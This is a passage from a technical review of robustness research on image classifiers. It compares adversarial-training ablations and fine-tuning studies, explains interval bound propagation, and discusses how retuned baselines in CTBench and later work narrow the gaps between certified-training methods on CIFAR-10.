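The augmentation step also added weight averaging and label smoothing. Singh and colleagues report that weight averaging had little or no effect. Removing label smoothing changed robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so the augmentation itself probably accounts for nearly all of the gain on ConvNeXt-T.

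Some of that gain comes from fairly mild changes. With the convolutional stem, pre-training and 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-T scored 42.2% with cropping only, 45.3% with Debenedetti's light augmentation and 47.5% with the heavy version. On ViT-S, the same three settings gave 44.3%, 43.6% and 44.0%. Heavy augmentation beat light augmentation by 2.2 points on ConvNeXt-T but made no clear difference on ViT-S.

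The stem's effect also depends on the network. With every other change in place, the convolutional stem added 0.9 points on ConvNeXt-T and 4.1 on ViT-S, for 3% and 8% more computation. It helped ConvNeXt-T far more against perturbations limited by Euclidean length, a kind of attack not used in training, raising accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4%. Testing only with the training attack would not have revealed most of this benefit.

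### Opposite results on weight decay

The two studies disagree sharply about strong weight decay. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 gained three points for Debenedetti's XCiT-S12. In Singh's recipe, with the convolutional stem, the same change reduced ViT-S from 44.0% to 37.2% and ConvNeXt-T from 47.5% to 27.5%. Lowering it to 0.005 made almost no difference. (Both groups used AdamW, so these values are not comparable with the 5 × 10⁻⁴ that suits SGD on CIFAR-10.)

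The network family can't be the whole explanation, because Debenedetti's ConvNeXt-T trained well with a weight decay of 0.5. Singh and colleagues kept the heavy augmentation, and combining it with strong weight decay may have restricted the network too much. Strong weight decay may also have erased useful pre-trained weights, which a randomly initialised network doesn't have. The two groups also used different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, and neither varied weight decay together with augmentation or initialisation.

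### A factorial study of fine-tuning

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet et al., 2025) tested many more combinations, but on a different problem. It used adversarial training to adapt networks pre-trained on large datasets to six small datasets. These have between about 1,000 and 7,000 training images each and cover aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, everyday objects and satellite photographs.

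The study crosses 40 pre-trained networks, called backbones, with two losses and three ways of adapting them:

- Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, for either 50 or 5 epochs.
- Linear probing trains only a new final layer, for 50 epochs.

The losses are plain adversarial training and TRADES. This gives 240 combinations and, over six datasets, 1,440 trained networks. Heuillet and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on clean images, on images with common defects such as blur, and under AutoAttack with three limits on the perturbation. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for every network, within 140 minutes of computing time per network. Few studies of adversarial training tune their baselines this evenly, although slower networks got fewer trials.

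The comparison across datasets uses the Borda score, a method from voting theory. Each way of adapting the networks has 80 pairs of backbone and loss. For each of the 30 combinations of dataset and test condition, a pair earns roughly one point for every other pair it beats, so the maximum is 2,370. The winner, a large ConvNeXt pre-trained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet and fine-tuned for 50 epochs with TRADES, scored 2,281.

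Heuillet and colleagues then used Welch's analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the variation within the groups would explain. They nested the tests, for example by comparing the two losses separately within small, medium and large networks. To identify which groups differed, they used Tukey's test at a 90% confidence level.

These tests show which differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but not how much of the variation each choice explains. The published scores allow a rough estimate of that. The method of adaptation made the largest difference. Averaged over all backbones, losses, datasets and test conditions, accuracy was about 38% after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning and 9% after 5 epochs. Among the 80 pairs with 50 epochs, the backbone explains about 80% of the variance in average accuracy and the loss about 9%. The remaining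 11% comes from chance and from interactions between backbone and loss.

TRADES had higher average accuracy than plain adversarial training for 34 of the 40 backbones, with a mean lead of 8.5 points. Heuillet and colleagues found that this lead grew with network size. Convolutional networks and convolution-attention hybrids benefited more from TRADES than pure attention networks did, whose average Borda scores were similar with either loss.

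The clearest interaction is between the type of pre-training and the method of adaptation. Five of the backbones had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. Backbones from this group took the top three places both after 5 epochs of fine-tuning and with linear probing, but after 50 epochs of fine-tuning the best of them came ninth. Testing only one method of adaptation would have led to a blanket recommendation for or against robust pre-training.

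Other conclusions are weaker because the study could not vary the backbones' properties independently. For example, all three backbones pre-trained on images with captions were large, and none of the adversarially pre-trained ones was small. Heuillet and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks often do best, but most of the high-ranking ones are ConvNeXts. A ResNet-50 with ordinary pre-training, which is also convolutional, ranked 64th and 65th of 80 with the two losses. The high rankings may therefore be due more to ConvNeXt's design than to convolution.

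They also suggest that fine-tuning works better with a different loss from the one used in robust pre-training, because on five of the six datasets the best adversarially pre-trained network was fine-tuned with a different loss. But all five of those networks had been pre-trained with plain adversarial training, so switching always meant fine-tuning with TRADES, which was usually better anyway. Even if switching had no effect, the best network would have a different loss on at least five of the six datasets about 11% of the time.

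### Larger pre-training datasets

More pre-training data did not reliably help. Singh and colleagues tried starting from the weights of networks also trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with about 21,000 classes. In three comparisons, robust accuracy changed by −0.4 to +0.2 points.

In the fine-tuning study, the effect of replacing standard ImageNet pre-training with the 22,000-class version varied by model. With TRADES and 50 epochs, the change raised the large ConvNeXt's average accuracy by 11 points but lowered the small ConvNeXt's by 2 and ViT-B's by 11. Each figure is uncertain because it comes from a single configuration with limited tuning, and the results don't support a general rule about which version is better.

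*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing models with pre-training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included geometric patterns laid over the image, changes of artistic style, and blur or noise, with no limit on the size of the change. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the model misclassify. It fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

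Those figures don't isolate the effect of data, because the models with more data were also usually larger (a correlation of 0.59) and differed in architecture and training method. DINOv2, a family of models trained on a carefully selected dataset, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, although some other models had about 155 times as much data. The results also provide little evidence about robustness to small worst-case perturbations. Most of these models had no adversarial training, and Debenedetti and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinarily trained transformers and ResNets both fell to 0% accuracy under strong attacks at 4/255.

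### Comparison with the CIFAR-10 results

The results conflict most obviously on augmentation. On CIFAR-10, CutMix added about three points to a Wide ResNet with weight averaging, but in Debenedetti's small transformer it was on average the most harmful of the four augmentations. That transformer may have lacked the capacity for harder images, since CutMix alone lowered its clean accuracy by five points. The small ResNets on CIFAR-10 also lost clean accuracy with CutMix. XCiT-S12's clean accuracy hardly changed when the heavy augmentation was removed, so capacity doesn't explain its results, and the weak training attack is a better explanation.

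Weight averaging gave almost no benefit in Singh's runs, unlike in the CIFAR-10 results. The dataset, network and initial weights also differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

How much initialisation matters depends on the network family. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and got 39.49% robust accuracy from random weights, 47.88% with added synthetic images, and 56.14% after adversarial pre-training on ImageNet, a gain of almost 17 points over random weights. But a WRN-28-10 with CutMix and weight averaging reached 57.50% from random weights, without any ImageNet images. The transformer's gain mostly made up for its poor performance on a small dataset, so it can't be used to predict how much pre-training would help a Wide ResNet.

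A lead on ImageNet can also disappear on CIFAR-10. At 8/255 on ImageNet, Singh's ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 29.6% robust accuracy, compared with 25.0% for XCiT-S12. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the two were nearly equal at 55.97% and 56.14%, though the ConvNeXt had higher clean accuracy. The two research groups used different fine-tuning recipes, which may have hidden a real difference.

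TRADES also did better in DeepMind's CIFAR-10 runs, by about one point, but that gain is not comparable in size to the 8.5-point lead in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figure is an average over clean, blurred and attacked images, with β fixed at 1 instead of the 5 or 6 usually used on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet ablations by Debenedetti and Singh don't show which loss is better, because both groups trained on ImageNet with cross-entropy alone.

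## Retuned baselines in certified training

The robust accuracies in the earlier comparisons are all upper bounds. Certified training instead aims to produce networks for which a program called a verifier can prove, one image at a time, that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof. No attack can lower it, so researchers can study the effects of tuning without worrying about weak attacks. Two recent studies retuned the field's main methods on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the newer methods have almost no lead in certified accuracy over the oldest one, but at 2/255 the best of them still lead by more than eight points.

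### Interval bound propagation

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an attack missing an adversarial perturbation. A small digit classifier still classified an image of an eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts, but an exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that made it classify the image as a two.

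Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range that must contain each neuron's value. Suppose a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 from two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. Without an attack, z is 0.4. The most damaging change lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which reduces z by 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. The opposite change raises z by the same amount, so z must lie between 0.1 and 0.7. If z is the correct class's logit minus the only other logit, the image is certified because z stays positive. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.15, the range becomes −0.05 to 0.85, and the proof fails because z could be negative.

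For a whole layer with weights W and bias b, the same calculation uses the centre μ and half-width r of each range:

$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\, r_{k-1}$$

ReLU then applies to both ends of the range, so −0.05 to 0.85 becomes 0 to 0.85.

The range is exact for one neuron but usually too wide in a deep network, because IBP treats neurons as if they varied independently. For example, if two neurons both copy a pixel between 0.5 and 0.7, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but IBP gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

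For training, Gowal and colleagues combine the lowest possible logit for the correct class with the highest possible logits for the others. The cross-entropy of these logits, L_IBP, is at least as large as the loss under any allowed perturbation. The training objective mixes it with the ordinary loss:

$$L = \kappa\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

Training starts with κ = 1 and a budget of zero, then gradually lowers κ to 1/2 and raises the budget. By contrast, PGD training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*).

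IBP raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.78% to 32.04%, even though tighter bounds already existed. During training, the network adapts so that IBP's ranges become narrow. Computing the bound also takes only about two passes through the network, and Gowal and colleagues used the time saved for more extensive tuning. Tuning may therefore have contributed to IBP's advantage from the start.

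Later methods change the bound or combine it with an attack. CROWN-IBP computes tighter bounds on the final outputs. SABR runs PGD, then applies IBP only to a small box around the adversarial example. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, and STAPS adds SABR's small box. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the PGD and IBP losses, (1 − α)L_PGD + αL_IBP.

### CTBench

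*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) re-ran these methods in a single codebase. On CIFAR-10, it used the same seven-layer convolutional network (CNN7), initialisation, optimiser and batch size throughout. Training lasted 160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255. It verified every network with MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. MN-BaB is a complete verifier, which means it would settle every problem if it had unlimited time. It splits hard problems into cases according to which ReLUs are active.

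CTBench tuned each method over a grid of settings, including the strength of an L1 penalty, the weight of the robust loss and the training budget. It also corrected the handling of batch normalisation. In some earlier code, the normalisation statistics changed between the clean and adversarial parts of a single training step, whereas CTBench sets them once per batch.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as originally published and in CTBench.

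| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, CTBench | 8/255, published | 8/255, CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% | 34.97% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 33.38% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 35.13% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 61.56% | 61.27% | 35.10% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 62.98% | 64.21% | 34.65% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 35.44% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, the two oldest methods improved by 3.1 points each and MTL-IBP by 1.2, which shrank MTL-IBP's lead over IBP from 10.4 to 8.4 points. At 8/255, the lead shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points. Averaged over three seeds, it was 0.24 points, with standard deviations of 0.28 for IBP and 0.18 for MTL-IBP, so there is no clear difference between the two. The abstract's statement that the advantage of recent algorithms "drops significantly" fits the results at 8/255 much better than those at 2/255.

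Part of the rise for the older methods may come from the verifier. Mao and colleagues tested their 2/255 networks with cheaper, incomplete verifiers too:

| Training method | IBP bounds only | IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

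If the published IBP result of 52.85% relied on IBP bounds alone, the better verifier accounts for 1.8 of the 3.1 points. The choice of verifier can also reverse the ranking. MTL-IBP is the best of these methods with the complete verifier and by far the worst with either verifier that needs little compute.

Mao and colleagues argue that they can't fully separate the effects of corrected code and tuning, because they could tune the weight of the robust loss only after fixing batch normalisation. They give one partial breakdown, for IBP on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so most of the gain in this case came from tuning.

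### Comparing whole trade-off curves

CTBench tuned mainly for certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object that a single score can't rank methods whose settings trade one accuracy for the other. They instead compare each method's Pareto front, the results that none of its other results match or beat on both measures. One method is clearly better only where its front lies beyond the other's.

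The fronts come from Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings already tried and uses it to choose the next ones. Each method had three searches of 100 trials at each budget. The searches estimated certified accuracy with verifiers that need little compute, and a complete verifier then tested a selection of the best networks. The table compares CTBench's results with similar points on the new fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

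| Method | 2/255, CTBench | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, CTBench | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

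CROWN-IBP improved the most. At 2/255, its clean accuracy was 8.7 points higher than in CTBench and its certified accuracy was 3.8 points higher. MTL-IBP's lead over it in certified accuracy fell from 7.3 to 3.6 points. IBP gained clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy at 2/255 was the same as in CTBench, 8.6 points behind MTL-IBP's.

The methods reach similar certified accuracy at 8/255 in both studies, but the studies differ on clean accuracy. In CTBench, MTL-IBP leads IBP by 5.8 points of clean accuracy. Another point on the retuned IBP front has 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, which reduces that lead to 1.6 points at nearly equal certified accuracy. IBP also has the highest clean accuracy listed at this budget, 62.20%, with 28.33% certified accuracy.

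Much of this difference comes from κ, the weight of the ordinary loss. The original 2018 IBP recipe ended with a weight of 0.5, but CTBench's best IBP settings for CIFAR-10 gave that loss no weight. In the retuned IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues list, the final weight ranges from about 0.2 to 0.9. Some of IBP's improvement therefore came from restoring the ordinary loss, which later papers had dropped.

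Mao and colleagues consider their correction to batch normalisation important, whereas Kaulen and colleagues kept the earlier conventions and still matched or beat most of CTBench's results. The correction may help with particular settings, but a wide search seems to make it unnecessary.

Small differences between the fronts mean little because the search trained each setting only once, so a setting could reach a front by chance. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three seeds, the standard deviations reached 0.5 points and some supposedly optimal settings were worse than others. They therefore disregard differences of up to 0.5 points from earlier results, and the retuned SABR and MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 are effectively tied in the table.

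They also tuned on the test images, as earlier work had, to keep the results comparable. In a separate experiment, they tuned on a held-out fifth of the training images, and the fronts at 2/255 were worse for every method. Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images, but tuning on test images has probably inflated the published scores in this field.

### The cost of a fair search

For the four methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the searches took about 880 hours and complete verification another 3,900, with one H100 GPU per job. Most of the verification time wasn't needed to compare methods. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut MTL-IBP's verification from 1,311 to 208 hours and left its front essentially unchanged, while reducing the number of trials did more harm.

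Every method got 300 trials, but the search covered 12 settings for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP, and 14 each for SABR and MTL-IBP. The same number of trials explores 14 settings less thoroughly than 12, which puts the newer methods at a disadvantage. But IBP trials are much faster. The IBP searches took 96 hours, compared with 237 for MTL-IBP, so an equal time budget would have given IBP about 740 trials. Either budget is defensible, but the choice affects which methods are favoured.

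Some of the searches were still improving when they ended. Kaulen and colleagues track the area under each front as the number of trials grows. At 2/255, the last 25 trials increased this area by 2.9% for CROWN-IBP but did not increase it for MTL-IBP. CROWN-IBP might therefore have closed more of the gap with a larger budget, even though it has fewer settings. At 8/255, SABR's area was still growing, by 1.4%.

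The range allowed for each setting also matters, because more trials can't find a value outside it. The search limited SABR's small box to half the width of the full one, but CTBench's best SABR network at 8/255 used 0.7 of the width. The best retuned SABR network listed at that budget used the maximum of 0.5, so the range may explain why its certified accuracy is slightly below CTBench's.

### New methods against the retuned ones

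*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains a certified network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. The baseline is CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, and De Palma trained each version six times. At 2/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51 ± 0.25% to 64.43 ± 0.24% (95% confidence intervals). At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point and certified accuracy did not clearly change.

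This comparison is more careful than most, but retuning an existing method gives a similar result. One of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks has 81.96% clean accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255. That result comes from a single selected run, and the verifiers differed, so the two results don't show which method is better. De Palma's method might also improve with a 300-trial search.

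Melis and colleagues train the network to imitate the teacher's class predictions instead of its features. They report certified accuracy up to 5.40 points higher than with feature imitation in the same setup. Kaulen's search included neither method.

### Lessons for adversarial training

Gradient masking cannot inflate certified accuracy, because a weak verifier can only underestimate a network's robustness. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. For CTBench's MTL-IBP networks, these bounds are 64.41% and 67.69% at 2/255, and 35.41% and 36.02% at 8/255. Adversarially trained networks rarely have a useful lower bound. De Palma's teacher network for 8/255 had 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first 500 test images.

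Unequal tuning, lucky seeds and selection on test images are problems in both certified and adversarial training, as the earlier comparisons of TRADES and plain PGD training showed. Trade-off curves would also be useful in adversarial training, where researchers could compare losses over a range of training budgets and, for TRADES, values of β.

Automated tuning would be harder to trust in adversarial training. In certified training, a fast verifier never certifies a vulnerable image, so the search can't gain from false proofs. The verifier may still rank networks badly. Among MTL-IBP's selected networks at 2/255, the rank correlation between fast and complete verification was only 0.33. A search that used PGD-10 as its fast test would have a worse problem, since hundreds of trials would give it many chances to find settings that cause gradient masking. Researchers would need to test at least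 the leading candidates with a more varied attack.

The effect sizes don't carry over to adversarial training, because these studies used small networks and the IBP loss restricts a network far more than PGD training does. The similar results at 8/255 may reflect a limit of IBP with ReLU networks. De Palma notes that networks designed to limit how much their output can change do better at that budget. The similar results therefore don't show that tuning would also remove the differences between adversarial training methods.

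CTBench's adversarial training baseline may also be undertuned. CTBench reports that SABR at 8/255 is slightly more robust to attack than PGD training (36.11% compared with 35.93%). De Palma's PGD-trained teacher, which has the same type of network and similar clean accuracy, reaches 41.62% under AutoAttack, 5.7 points higher than CTBench's PGD result.
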